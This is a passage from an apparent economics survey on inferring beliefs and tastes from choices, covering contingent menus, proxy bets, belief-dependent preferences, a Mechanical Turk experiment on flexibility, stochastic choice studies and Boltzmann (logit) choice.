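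Even small errors in updating can have large effects on the beliefs and values an observer infers. Suppose a manager correctly thinks that half of the applicants are unsuitable, has equal stakes, and uses a test that is right 75% of the time. After a pass, she puts the chance that the applicant is unsuitable at 25%, as she should. After a failure she should put it at 75%, but she underreacts and puts it at 67%. If the observer assumes that she is Bayesian, only a stakes ratio of 3 makes her average belief with the test equal her belief without it. Her belief without the test then appears to be 25%, and her beliefs with it appear to be 10% and 40%, which also average 25%. The observer wrongly concludes that she thinks well of the applicants and is very worried about bad hires.

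Some updating errors are easier to detect. If the test were right 80% of the time and she thought 40% of those who passed were unsuitable, instead of the correct 20%, no ratio would make the averages equal, so the observer would know that one of the assumptions was false.

The test may also change what the manager cares about. Suppose that it is right 80% of the time and the manager knows that half of the applicants are unsuitable. He has equal stakes, but would face special blame for hiring an unsuitable applicant who had failed the test. If the blame triples his stakes after a failure, the observer will calculate a ratio of about 0.6 and a prior of 62%. The observer would conclude that the manager cares less about bad hires than good ones, even though his fear of a bad hire produced these estimates.

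### Menus that depend on an objective state

In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) returns to rankings of menus but lets the menu depend on something that everyone can observe. The main example is a retailer who signs a supply contract before learning how much demand she will face. The contract can't depend on demand, because only she will observe it, but the set of quantities it lets her choose from can depend on a public index of consumer confidence.

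If g(i) is the menu available in objective state i, the agent values the whole arrangement at

V(g) = Σᵢ φ(i) Σₛ μᵢ(s) · max{Uₛ(p) : p in g(i)}.

Here φ(i) is the probability of objective state i, and μᵢ(s) is the probability that the agent will have taste s if i occurs. The strength of each taste is part of Uₛ, which doesn't depend on i.

To see how this helps, suppose that half of Clara's evenings are cold. She expects to want steak with probability 0.9 on a cold evening and 0.6 on a warm one, which averages to the 3/4 she had before. We couldn't tell her apart from Dan or Fay, who expected to want steak half of the time, by her ranking of ordinary menus.

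The observer offers her a restaurant whose menu has salad and a raffle ticket that gives her steak with a stated probability and salad otherwise. A higher chance of steak benefits her only when she wants steak. She is indifferent between raising that chance by two percentage points on cold evenings and by three points on warm ones, because 2 × 0.9 = 3 × 0.6. The strength of her taste for steak multiplies both sides and cancels. The observer can therefore infer from her indifference that she thinks she is 1.5 times as likely to want steak on a cold evening as on a warm one.

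A second restaurant always serves steak and raffles salad. Four extra points on cold evenings are worth as much to her as one on warm evenings, so she thinks she is a quarter as likely to want salad when it is cold. If x and y are her probabilities of wanting steak on cold and warm evenings, then

x = 1.5y and 1 − x = (1 − y)/4.

The only solution is x = 0.9 and y = 0.6. The observer can then divide these probabilities out of her menu values to find that her taste for salad is three times as strong as her taste for steak.

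None of this uses what Clara later orders, so the observer doesn't have to assume that her expectations are correct. If Fay expects to want steak with probability 0.7 on cold evenings and 0.3 on warm ones, her trade-offs reveal those beliefs, even if she actually wants it more or less often than that.

The method works only if the agent's beliefs about her tastes vary enough with the objective state. If Clara thought the weather made no difference, both ratios would be 1, and any pair with x = y would fit. Sadowski proves that, when φ is given, the beliefs are unique if and only if there are as many linearly independent conditional beliefs as there are possible tastes. Beliefs are linearly independent if none is a weighted combination of the others. So if Clara might want steak, salad or fish, two kinds of weather are too few.

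Sadowski gives an equivalent condition on choices, the Relevant Objective States axiom. Under this axiom, if in some objective state the agent strictly prefers having both menus A and B to having only B, then there must be an objective state in which she isn't indifferent between A and B.

The observer also needs to know φ, and can take it from weather records if Clara's beliefs about the weather agree with them. Otherwise Sadowski derives φ by choosing some prizes, such as a dollar and nothing, and assuming that their utilities are the same in every objective state. This is the convention about dollars that made Ann's and Bea's beliefs hard to determine.

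Separating Clara's beliefs from her tastes requires assuming that the weather changes only how likely each taste is. Quinn thinks he is equally likely to want steak or salad in any weather. On cold evenings, getting the dish he wants is worth 1.8 if it is steak and 0.6 if it is salad. On warm evenings, it is worth 1.2 for steak and 2.4 for salad. He ranks all weather-dependent menus exactly as Clara does, because in each kind of weather, the probability of wanting a dish multiplied by the value of getting it is the same for both of them.

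No ranking of these menus could reveal the difference. Sadowski proves that whenever a model with weather-dependent strengths fits, a model with fixed strengths also fits, and therefore cautions that the assumption matters when an observer uses the beliefs to predict later choices. An observer who mistook Quinn for Clara would expect him to order steak 75% of the time instead of 50%.

### Betting on something the agent doesn't care about

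Leo's method requires many applicants, and Clara's requires menus that few restaurants offer. A single event, such as one man's recovery from paralysis, requires different data. Tsakas adds a second uncertain event, called a proxy, in which the agent has no stake once the original state is known.

In Tsakas's example, the paralysed man is unknowingly enrolled in a trial of a promising drug. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which one he got. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers or stays paralysed, but in either case it makes no difference to her whether he took the drug.

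The observer asks her to bet on whether he got the drug, and settles the bet only if he recovers. All the possible payments then occur in a world where he has recovered, so a dollar has the same value in each of them, and her bets reveal her belief. Suppose she thinks that, if he recovers, the chance that he took the drug is 80%. A second bet, settled only if he stays paralysed, gives 40%. If x is her overall probability that he will recover, these beliefs must average to the known 50%:

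0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5,

so x = 0.25. This includes her hopes for the drug. To find what she would have believed without the trial, the observer calculates her probability of recovery if he got the placebo. She gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his getting the placebo and recovering, and 0.5 to his getting the placebo. Her original belief was therefore 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

The observer can now rule out recovery chances of 90% and 50%, which also fitted her indifference about the insurance policy, and conclude that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. If the observer had instead asked her for the chance of recovery and paid her by the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty based on the squared error, she would have maximised her expected utility by answering 90%.

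Tsakas requires four conditions:

- The agent has no stakes in the proxy once the original state is known.
- Some event involving the proxy leaves her original belief unchanged. Here it is getting the placebo.
- She accepts the known probabilities of the proxy.
- Her beliefs about the proxy in the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this means only that the proxy and the state are correlated.

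The observer can check the last condition from the agent's bets if the condition about stakes holds. Bets can't establish the other three, so the method is compatible with Baccelli's argument that choices alone can't fully separate beliefs from values. Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets researchers replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another.

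The assumption about stakes fails if the drug has side effects. Suppose they are expensive to treat, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to the wife if her husband recovers with the drug as if he recovers without it. We would then infer from her bets that, if he recovers, she thinks the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) that he took the drug, when she actually thinks they are 2 to 1 (67%). With 67%, the same calculation gives a 25% chance of recovery without the trial instead of 10%.

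An observer who is worried about one proxy can look for another. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery, or a doctor's prediction that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. The observer can also construct a proxy by mixing real expert predictions with random ones and drawing one from the mixture. The wife learns the drawn prediction and the chance that it is real. The observer doesn't need to know how accurate she considers the experts, as long as she thinks their predictions contain some information.

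Lu and Tsakas both reconstruct the agent's joint beliefs about the state and a second variable, but from different data. Lu obtains the overall distribution of signals from choice frequencies, and either knows how the signals depend on the state or infers this from the two treatments. Tsakas takes the overall distribution of the proxy from public facts and uses bets to learn how the agent thinks the proxy depends on the state. Tsakas's method can therefore handle an event that happens only once, and it doesn't require the agent's beliefs about that event to be accurate.

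This would let an observer distinguish Nora from Leo. Suppose each manager sees that an applicant passed the 80% test and accepts a 50% chance that the computer generated the result at random. Leo will think there is a 62% chance that the pass was real if the applicant turns out to be suitable, and a 29% chance if the applicant turns out to be unsuitable. Nora's answers will be 70% and 36%. From these answers, the observer can calculate that Leo originally gave the applicant a 50% chance of being suitable, and Nora 25%. This works only if the managers don't care whether the pass was real once they know how good the applicant is, which might be false if a real pass would excuse a bad hire.

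### When people care what they believe

Supporters of a political candidate often rate that candidate's chances of winning higher than opponents do. Many researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, but Tsakas points out that state-dependent utility could also produce it. Someone who plans to move abroad if her candidate loses may find that money buys less there, so she will bet more on a victory than her beliefs justify. A proxy could correct for this. But some people may also enjoy believing that their candidate will win, and so distort the evidence. Economists call such preferences belief-dependent.

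Belief-dependent preferences conflict with both of Lu's assumptions. News changes how good the agent feels about an outcome as well as how likely she thinks it is, and she may not update by Bayes' rule. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, explains why Bayesian updating would make it harder to measure such preferences. Suppose an investor's pleasure is proportional to the probability she gives to a rising market. If she is Bayesian, any source of news will leave her average belief, and so her average pleasure, unchanged. Her choice between sources therefore can't reveal how much she enjoys being optimistic, although the same averaging made it possible to identify Leo's stakes.

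Salonia's solution is to study how people rank contingent menus when the menu that appears also gives them information about the state. For example, an investor who opens her banking app learns her balance and can then buy or sell. If she doesn't open it, she learns nothing and can't trade. In Sadowski's model the agent learns the objective state before she chooses from the menu, but in Salonia's she gets only a clue about it.

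In Salonia's model, the agent knows in advance that she will be tempted to distort the news. She compromises between the best option under the Bayesian posterior and the best option under the belief she would like to hold. Her ranking of contingent menus identifies her prior, her tastes for outcomes and beliefs, the distorted beliefs, and the weight she gives them.

One of Salonia's examples is a donor who divides 10 dollars between herself and a stranger. Only a fraction e of what she gives will arrive. If she gives x, her utility is

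log(10 − x) + (expected e) · x,

so she gives 10 − 1/(expected e). Suppose e is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and that she can find out which before deciding. With accurate beliefs, she would give 5 dollars after bad news and 8 after good news. But she enjoys thinking that her gift does a lot of good, so once she has seen any news she will convince herself that e is 0.5 and give 8 dollars. Judged in advance by the true odds, learning e would be worth 3.65 if she used the information properly and 3.49 if she distorted it. Deciding without it is worth 3.55, so she prefers not to know.

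The observer can detect this by letting her commit in advance to a gift for each piece of news. If she refuses the information when she has to decide afterwards, but accepts it when she can commit to giving 5 dollars after bad news, she probably expects to distort the news. Someone who was afraid of becoming selfish would instead commit to giving more than she would otherwise choose.

Salonia has to assume that distorted beliefs are the only source of temptation. One axiom requires that the agent feel no temptation when the menu contains an option that is best under both the Bayesian posterior and her favourite belief. An investor who simply enjoys gambling might violate this axiom, since a risky share could tempt her even when a safe one is best under both beliefs. But if she enjoys gambling only when the market looks good, her wish to lock her account could look like fear of her own optimism.

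## An experiment with workers who choose their pay contracts

Ahn and Sarver's two axioms link the options people value having on a menu to the ones they later choose. Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, tested both axioms on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. The menus offered different amounts of work. Someone who can't predict how energetic she will feel may want to put off deciding how much to do.

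The job was to add pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 369 and 458. There were three main contracts:

- Low paid 20 cents for 20 correct answers.
- High paid 40 cents for 50.
- Flex had both targets, so a worker could stop at 20 answers for 20 cents or go on to 50 for 40 cents.

Workers had 15 minutes and could stop whenever they liked, so every contract also let them do nothing for no pay.

Each worker first did one session under each contract, in random order. Dean and McNeill then used price lists to measure how much she valued the contracts. Each list had eleven lines, and each line offered a choice between two contracts, usually with a side payment added to one. The side payments ranged from 50 cents for the left contract on the first line to 50 cents for the right contract on the last. A worker who chose Flex over High plus one cent must have strictly preferred Flex. The computer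 then drew one line at random, and the worker did a fourth session under the contract she had chosen on it, which gave her a reason to answer honestly. Workers earned $1.35 on average, including 25 cents for taking part.

The main experiment had 239 participants, and many of them answered carelessly. No contract paid more than 40 cents, so nobody should have turned down a side payment of 50 cents to get a contract she liked better. The right-hand side became more attractive with every line, so nobody should have switched to the right-hand contract and then back again. Dean and McNeill excluded everyone who made either mistake on the lists comparing Low, High and Flex, which removed 48% of the participants and left 124.

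### Paying for an option and using it

Of these 124 workers, 43 (35%) would pay to have Flex instead of Low and also to have Flex instead of High. Dean and McNeill also asked about contracts with a low target of 15, 10 or 5 answers. Across the four targets, 48% of the workers paid for flexibility at least once. Only 6% ever strictly preferred a smaller menu, as Hana did when she avoided restaurants that served cake.

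Careless answers may account for some of the apparent preference for flexibility. Dean and McNeill calculate that 17% of people would show it if they picked at random among all consistent rankings of the contracts, and 6% if they answered each comparison at random. But 43% of all 239 participants showed it, which means about half of the excluded participants did. If those people were not paying attention, inattention produces this pattern much more often than these two benchmarks suggest.

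Axiom 1 says that people who would pay to add an option must sometimes use it. In the session with the Flex contract, 37% of the workers who strictly preferred Flex to High stopped at the low target, compared with 9% of the other workers. Of those who strictly preferred Flex to Low, 77% reached the high target, compared with 42% of the others. The axiom requires only that the 37% and the 77% be above zero, so comparing them with the other workers' rates is a more demanding test.

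Under Axiom 2, people who use an option should value having it added to their menu, unless they chose it only because of a tie. Thirty workers stopped at the low target under Flex, and 83% of them strictly preferred Flex to High. Of the 77 who reached the high target, 71% strictly preferred Flex to Low. To allow for ties, Dean and McNeill dropped the workers who had no strict preference among the three contracts, and the figures rose to 96% (25 of 26 workers) and 83% (55 of 66). Dropping these workers could only raise the figures, because all of them had counted against the axiom. Some of them may have been indifferent between the targets or valued an option at less than a cent, but others may not have thought about which contract would suit them.

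The order of events also made the test easier to pass. These workers answered the price lists after they had used all three contracts, so a worker who had just stopped at 20 answers knew that she might do so again. Gus booked restaurants as if he would always want salad and then sometimes ordered steak. He might have passed the test if he had ordered before he booked.

### What the workers were uncertain about

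In a second treatment, Dean and McNeill added uncertainty about the job. They recruited 149 new participants, of whom 61 passed the attention test, this time applied to six price lists. The low target was again 20 answers for 20 cents. To earn 40 cents, workers needed 30 answers under an easy contract and 70 under a hard one. Under a random contract, the number was equally likely to be 30 or 70, and workers learned which after they chose the contract but before they started work.

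Under the random contract, 41% of the workers paid for flexibility, compared with 23% under the easy contract and 16% under the hard one. This makes sense for a worker who would do 30 sums for 40 cents but wouldn't do 70 sums for the same money. She has no use for the low target if the contract is easy, or for the high target if it is hard, but she wants both while she doesn't know which contract she will get.

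Uncertainty can therefore make people want flexibility. But the workers in this treatment were uncertain about the job, and they knew the odds. The treatment doesn't show that the workers in the main experiment wanted flexibility because they were uncertain about their own tastes. Those in the main experiment used the contract soon after choosing it, so it isn't obvious what they could have been so unsure about.

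Dean and McNeill think workers more likely paid for flexibility because they were unsure how they would weigh effort against money once they started than because they feared running out of time. They found little evidence of that fear. Workers used more than 85% of the time without reaching the target in only 13 of the 248 sessions with a high target. Workers who had been too slow to reach 50 answers in some session paid for flexibility less often than the others (17% against 39%), although a gap of this size could be due to chance.

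### One choice from each worker

Ahn and Sarver's model describes how often one person chooses each option. Dean and McNeill saw each worker choose only once under the assigned Flex contract, so they estimated choice frequencies for groups of workers with similar rankings. Of the 43 workers who paid for flexibility, 65% reached the high target, 28% stopped at the low one and 7% did nothing. Each of them might vary in these proportions from day to day, or most of them might make the same choice every time and the group's choices vary because its members differ.

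The price lists are some evidence against the second explanation, since a worker who is sure she will do 50 sums has no reason to pay for the low target. But she might still pay a cent for it because she values freedom of choice for its own sake. She would then violate Axiom 1, but her group could still pass the test because others in it stopped at 20.

Group frequencies can also mislead an observer who tries to divide beliefs out of menu values. Suppose Olga expects to want the high target 90% of the time and Paul expects to want it 40% of the time. Both are right, and each gains 10 cents from having the target they want, whichever it is. Olga will pay 9 cents to add the high target to Low and 1 cent to add the low target to High, while Paul will pay 4 cents and 6 cents. Together they choose the high target 65% of the time. An observer who divides both workers' values for adding the high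 target by 65%, and for adding the low target by 35%, will wrongly conclude that having the target she wants matters almost five times as much to Olga when she wants the high one as when she wants the low one, and that it matters almost three times as much to Paul when he wants the low one as when he wants the high one.

Dean and McNeill didn't attempt this division, and with one choice per worker they couldn't have recovered anyone's probabilities or utilities. They also left several of the model's other axioms untested. The most important is linearity, which Gul and Pesendorfer need to identify the probabilities of tastes. Testing it requires people to choose lotteries from menus, but even the workers with random contracts knew how many answers they needed before they decided how much to do. Le Yaouanq's experiment on forgetfulness came closer to measuring individual frequencies.

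The problem with pooled data also arises outside menu choice. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalyses a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's over fruit snacks in 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks in 61%. If everyone had the same tastes and only the difference in value between two snacks affected how consistently they chose, the last figure would be at least 84%, because KitKat and fruit snacks would differ most in value. A researcher might conclude from the lower figure that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

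But people with fixed tastes who never hesitate could produce the same figures. This would happen if they ranked the snacks as follows:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

In this experiment and another on judging images, Si finds that differences between people explain the pooled data better than the difficulty of the comparisons does. If each person has a fixed ranking, and 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at least 80% must prefer A to C. A figure of 60% would therefore show that differences between people's fixed rankings can't fully explain the data.

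### Why the same person chooses differently

Observing one person many times avoids this problem, but the observer still has to explain why that person's choices vary. In random expected utility, they vary because the person's tastes change. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examine two other possibilities, indifference and learning. They had 308 people choose from each of 15 menus of lotteries five times.

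The choices of 68 people (22%) satisfied two conditions that random utility implies, one of which is that adding options never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. But the choices of 65 of the 68 also fitted a single fixed ranking with ties, so these people may have switched only between lotteries they liked equally. In that case, the frequencies reflect how they break ties, not how likely they are to have each taste.

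The low figure of 22% is only weak evidence against random utility, because five choices from each menu give a poor estimate of a frequency. Someone who chooses a lottery half the time from each of two menus might, by chance, choose it twice from the smaller menu and three times from the larger one, which would look like a violation.

People also became more consistent with practice, although they received no feedback. The share whose choices fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. An observer who combines all five rounds may therefore mistake early confusion for changing tastes. Expected utility fitted the choices imperfectly. Even with ties allowed, only 63% of participants satisfied independence, the condition behind linearity, on the one pair of menus that tested it.

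A third possibility is that people want to mix. Clara might order steak on three evenings out of four because she likes that proportion, not because her tastes change. Her orders would then be no evidence of how likely she thinks she is to want steak. Agranov and Ortoleva argued in 2017 that much inconsistency is deliberate. When they asked 80 people the same question three times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated, 71% changed their answer at least once. About 29% paid at least once for a coin flip to decide for them.

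In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's repeated choices match the mixtures they say they want. They had 103 students choose from 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, with the repetitions spread out. For each pair, the students then picked an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. Someone who wanted a 3-to-1 mixture could pick an urn with that ratio or choose one lottery three times out of four. The students picked a mixed urn in about a quarter of cases, and the urn matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those.

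Students who randomised would often miss their intended proportion by chance, but about 40% of the cases would still have matched if they had randomised independently with the probabilities they later picked. Deliberate mixing is also rare when it costs money. In another of their experiments, people chose a costly coin flip 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never chose one.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, asked people to choose between a lottery and a mixture they had made. Suppose someone uses a slider to set a mixture of 70% lottery A and 30% lottery B. Adeney later asks her to mix A with that mixture. If she made the mixture because she liked it better than either lottery, she should put all the weight on the mixture. If the 70% reflected a noisy preference for A, she should lean towards A again, because the mixture still contains some B.

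Adeney recruited 900 people across three versions of the experiment. In the main slider version, 14.8% of the answers where people had made a genuine mixture were consistent with a taste for mixing, and 75.7% were consistent with stochastic choice. Random slider settings would satisfy the condition for stochastic choice 59.6% of the time, so the 75.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. They would satisfy the condition for a taste for mixing 18.2% of the time, slightly more often than people did. Some participants may not have recognised their own mixtures. When Adeney told people that one lottery in each question came from the first part, the share consistent with a taste for mixing rose to 23.7%.

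Adeney's "stochastic choice" covers both changing tastes and errors, so these results don't specifically support random expected utility. That model predicts that the person who put 70% on A will do so again, because whenever she prefers A to B she also prefers A to any mixture of the two. Adeney required only that she put more than half on A. Taken literally, random expected utility also implies that she will always move the slider to one end unless she is exactly indifferent. In the main version, about half of the answers were in between.

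Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think inconsistent choices are mostly errors, which people make more often when two options are close in value. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 separate choices and found that students were less consistent when the expected utilities of the two lotteries were closer. Changing tastes could produce a similar pattern, since a small change in someone's attitude to risk can reverse their choice between two lotteries they value almost equally.

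Choices of plainly inferior lotteries separate the two explanations better. Dohmen and Gerasimou included pairs in which one lottery was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. About 8% of participants chose the inferior lottery at least once, but none of them chose it every time. Nobody who prefers more money to less would prefer the inferior lottery, so these choices were probably mistakes.

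## The same choice frequencies read as Boltzmann noise

If people make more mistakes when choosing between options they value almost equally, how often they err shows how strong their preferences are. Psychologists have long known that people asked which of two lines is longer make more mistakes as the difference shrinks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace the same idea in economics to Gérard Debreu, who in 1958 defined a utility function u such that someone picks a over b more often than c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d).

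Boltzmann choice is the most widely used rule of this kind. The probability of choosing option a from menu A is

P(a | A) = exp(u(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/T),

where the sum runs over everything on the menu and T is the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the agent almost always picks the best option. At a very high temperature, it picks almost at random. When we divide the probability of a by the probability of b, the sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

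ln(P(a | A)/P(b | A)) = (u(a) − u(b))/T.

The log odds equal the difference in value divided by the temperature.

Suppose Rosa orders steak on 75% of evenings and salad on 25%, just as Clara does, but follows this rule with a temperature of 1. Her odds are 3 to 1, so she values steak at ln 3, or about 1.10, more than salad. Her 75% reflects the strength of one fixed preference, while Clara's is the probability that she wants steak. If steak's advantage doubled for Rosa, her odds would rise to 9 to 1 and she would order it 90% of the time. A similar change for Clara wouldn't affect her orders. An observer who applies the wrong model will therefore mistake the probability of wanting steak for the strength of a preference, or the reverse.

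### Where the formula comes from

Economists usually derive the formula from taste shocks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the derivation, which builds on Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and John Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. If everyone chooses optimally and the observer sees everything they care about, people in the same situation should all make the same choice, but they don't. McFadden and Rust therefore assumed that people also care about something the observer can't see.

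On a given evening, each dish is worth u plus a shock ε to Rosa. She sees the shocks before she orders and picks the dish with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with an average of zero, so

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/T − γ)),

where γ is about 0.577. The difference between two such shocks has a logistic distribution. Steak therefore comes out ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(u(steak) − u(salad))/T)), which is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

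The same assumption gives the value of a menu. The best dish is worth at most m only if every dish is worth at most m, so we multiply the probabilities for the individual dishes and get

exp(−exp(−m/T − γ) · Σ_b exp(u(b)/T)).

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted up by T ln Σ_b exp(u(b)/T). That shift, called the log-sum, is the average value of Rosa's best dish.

A different derivation has no shocks. Suppose Rosa chooses the probabilities q(b) with which she will order each dish, and wants to maximise

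Σ_b q(b)u(b) + T · H(q), where H(q) = −Σ_b q(b) ln q(b).

H, the entropy of her choice, is zero if she always orders the same dish and highest if she orders every dish equally often. At the best q, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one dish to another, so u(b) − T ln q(b) must be the same for every dish. This makes q(b) proportional to exp(u(b)/T). Rawat and Rust trace the use of entropy in machine learning to a framework that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008.

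The highest value Rosa can reach is again the log-sum. With odds of 3 to 1, she gets an average of 0.82 from the food and 0.56 from the entropy, for a total of ln 4, or 1.39. In the model with shocks, the 0.56 is the average shock of the dish she orders. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about entropy for its own sake, but they cite a 2015 result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which entropy represents the utility people give up to learn about the options.

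The formula can also describe mistakes. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers an agent's reward function from a sequence of its actions. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version in 2007, in which an expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and α, one divided by the temperature, represents how much the observer trusts the expert to choose well. They assumed the formula instead of deriving it, as a convenient way to make large losses of value rarer than small ones.

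All three accounts predict that Rosa will order each dish with the same frequency from a given menu. If her choices vary because of taste shocks, she is right to order salad when she does, but if they vary because of errors, she loses 1.10 in utility each time she orders it.

### What a longer menu is worth

The accounts also differ on how Rosa ranks menus before dinner. With the temperature set at 1 and the value of salad at 0, on every account a restaurant with only steak is worth 1.10 to her and one with only salad is worth 0, because she has nothing to choose and the shocks average zero.

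If she enjoys the taste shocks, a menu with both dishes is worth the log-sum, ln(3 + 1) = 1.39. Adding salad to a steak-only menu raises its value by 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, and adding steak to a salad-only menu raises it by 1.39. If her choices vary because of errors and she knows it, she expects to get the steak three times out of four, so the menu with both is worth ¾ × 1.10 = 0.82. Adding salad to a steak-only menu then lowers its value by 0.27. If she makes the same errors but doesn't expect to, she thinks she will always order steak, so the menu with both is worth 1.10 and adding salad makes no difference.

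Under random expected utility, the two gains are ¼ of the diner's gap for salad and ¾ of her gap for steak. Her orders don't restrict the gaps, so any pair of positive numbers is possible.

| Explanation of the 75/25 split | Value of a menu with both | Gain from adding salad to {steak} | Gain from adding steak to {salad} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks that the diner enjoys | 1.39 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
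| Errors that she anticipates | 0.82 | −0.27 | 0.82 |
| Errors that she doesn't anticipate | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Random expected utility | Clara: 1.50 | Any positive number (Clara: 0.75) | Any positive number (Clara: 0.75) |

An observer can infer only the signs and ratios of these numbers. If the temperature and steak's advantage both doubled, every number in Rosa's three rows would double, but she would order exactly as before.

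The signs show whether she would pay to have salad added, pay to have it removed, or do neither. To find the ratios, the observer can offer her a draw that decides which restaurant she goes to. If she anticipates her errors, she is indifferent between the restaurant with both dishes and a draw that sends her to the steak-only restaurant with probability 3/4 and to the salad-only one otherwise. If she enjoys the shocks, she prefers the restaurant with both dishes to any draw between the other two. She is then indifferent between a certain trip to the steak-only restaurant and a draw that sends her to the one with both dishes with probability 0.79 and to the salad-only one otherwise, because 0.79 × 1.39 = 1.10.

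The manager wants to drop salad from the menu. This would harm Rosa if her tastes vary and help her if she makes errors, but her orders are the same in both cases.

Asking which single-dish restaurant she prefers is a simpler way to tell Clara from every version of Rosa. In each of Rosa's rows, adding steak gains 1.10 more than adding salad, so she must value the steak-only restaurant 1.10 more than the salad-only one. Clara is indifferent between them. Someone whose rare taste for salad was even stronger than Clara's would prefer the salad-only restaurant despite ordering steak three times as often, which Boltzmann choice with a fixed preference can't explain.

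Some of the patterns have more than one explanation. A random-expected-utility diner with a gap of 1.85 when she wants steak and 1.15 when she wants salad has the same gains as Rosa would if she enjoyed her shocks. A zero gain from salad could mean that a diner didn't expect her errors or that, like Gus, she failed to foresee one of her tastes.

Errors alone, anticipated or not, never make a menu with both dishes better than a menu with only the better dish. This is evidence that errors don't fully explain why some workers in Dean and McNeill's experiment paid for flexibility. Those workers must have expected their tastes to vary or enjoyed having the choice.

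### Mixing both dishes with the same third one

A second test uses only choices from menus. The steak is replaced with a ticket that gives steak if a coin lands heads and soup if it lands tails, and the salad with a ticket that gives salad on heads and soup on tails. Clara still chooses the steak ticket 75% of the time, as Gul and Pesendorfer's linearity axiom requires. For Rosa, the coin halves the difference in value between the options, from ln 3 to ½ ln 3. Her odds fall from 3 to √3, or about 1.73, so she chooses the steak ticket 63% of the time. If the tickets gave steak or salad with probability one in ten, she would choose the steak ticket 53% of the time.

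This test can distinguish enjoyed taste shocks from random expected utility even when the menu gains match. In the Boltzmann model, each ticket has its own shock, which is as large on average as the shock to a whole dish. Under random expected utility, the shock belongs to the dish, so a ticket with a half chance of steak carries half of steak's shock. The coin flip would halve both the shocks and the difference in value, and the choices would still split 75/25.

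The test assumes the temperature stays fixed. If Rosa's temperature also halved when she chose between tickets, perhaps because she judged differences relative to what was at stake, she too would choose the steak ticket 75% of the time. A result of 63% wouldn't prove tastes are fixed either, because a diner with changing tastes might pay less attention to a choice that had only an even chance of mattering.

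Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. They gave people 37 pairs of lotteries, and versions of the same pairs that paid half as much, and let them toss a coin instead of choosing. People chose the coin toss more often for the halved pairs, where the lotteries differed less in value. But the experiment doesn't show whether the 63% prediction is right, because it measured how often people chose the coin toss, not how often they switched between lotteries.

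Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also answer an argument against reading frequencies as strength of preference. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that differences in expected utility explained little of the inconsistency in their data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this analysis also labelled each pair easy or hard, and that the experiment had no pairs in between, so the labels absorbed almost all of the effect of the utility differences.

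Delay can have the same effect as the coin. In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015), an impatient agent makes Boltzmann choices now about things she will receive later. If Rosa orders so far ahead that dinner is worth half as much to her today, she picks steak 63% of the time, and with longer delays her choice approaches an even split. Under random expected utility, someone who orders before learning their taste has no reason to vary their order, so Emil would always order steak, which is worth 0.75 to him on average, against 0.25 for salad. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider such perfectly predictable advance choices implausible, which is one reason they attach the shocks to actions rather than to what the agent eventually consumes.

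### Listing the same dish twice

Under Boltzmann choice, the ratio between the frequencies of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that if choices have this property, and the agent picks each option at least some of the time, we can give each option a fixed weight so that its frequency equals its share of the menu's total weight. For Rosa, steak has a weight of 3 and salad has 1.

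If the restaurant prints the steak twice, the weights are 3, 3 and 1, so Rosa orders steak 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. Clara still orders it 75% of the time, because a second listing doesn't make her want steak more often. The usual example is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, Boltzmann choice implies that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. That prediction makes sense for someone who is pressing buttons partly at random, but not for someone who cares only about how she travels.

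Duplicates have an even stranger effect on the ranking of menus. If Rosa enjoys her taste shocks, a menu with one steak is worth ln 3 to her and a menu that lists the same steak twice is worth ln 6, so the second listing adds 0.69. Adding salad instead would add only 0.29. She therefore prefers the menu with the duplicate steak to the one with steak and salad, because the model gives each listing its own chance of a good shock.

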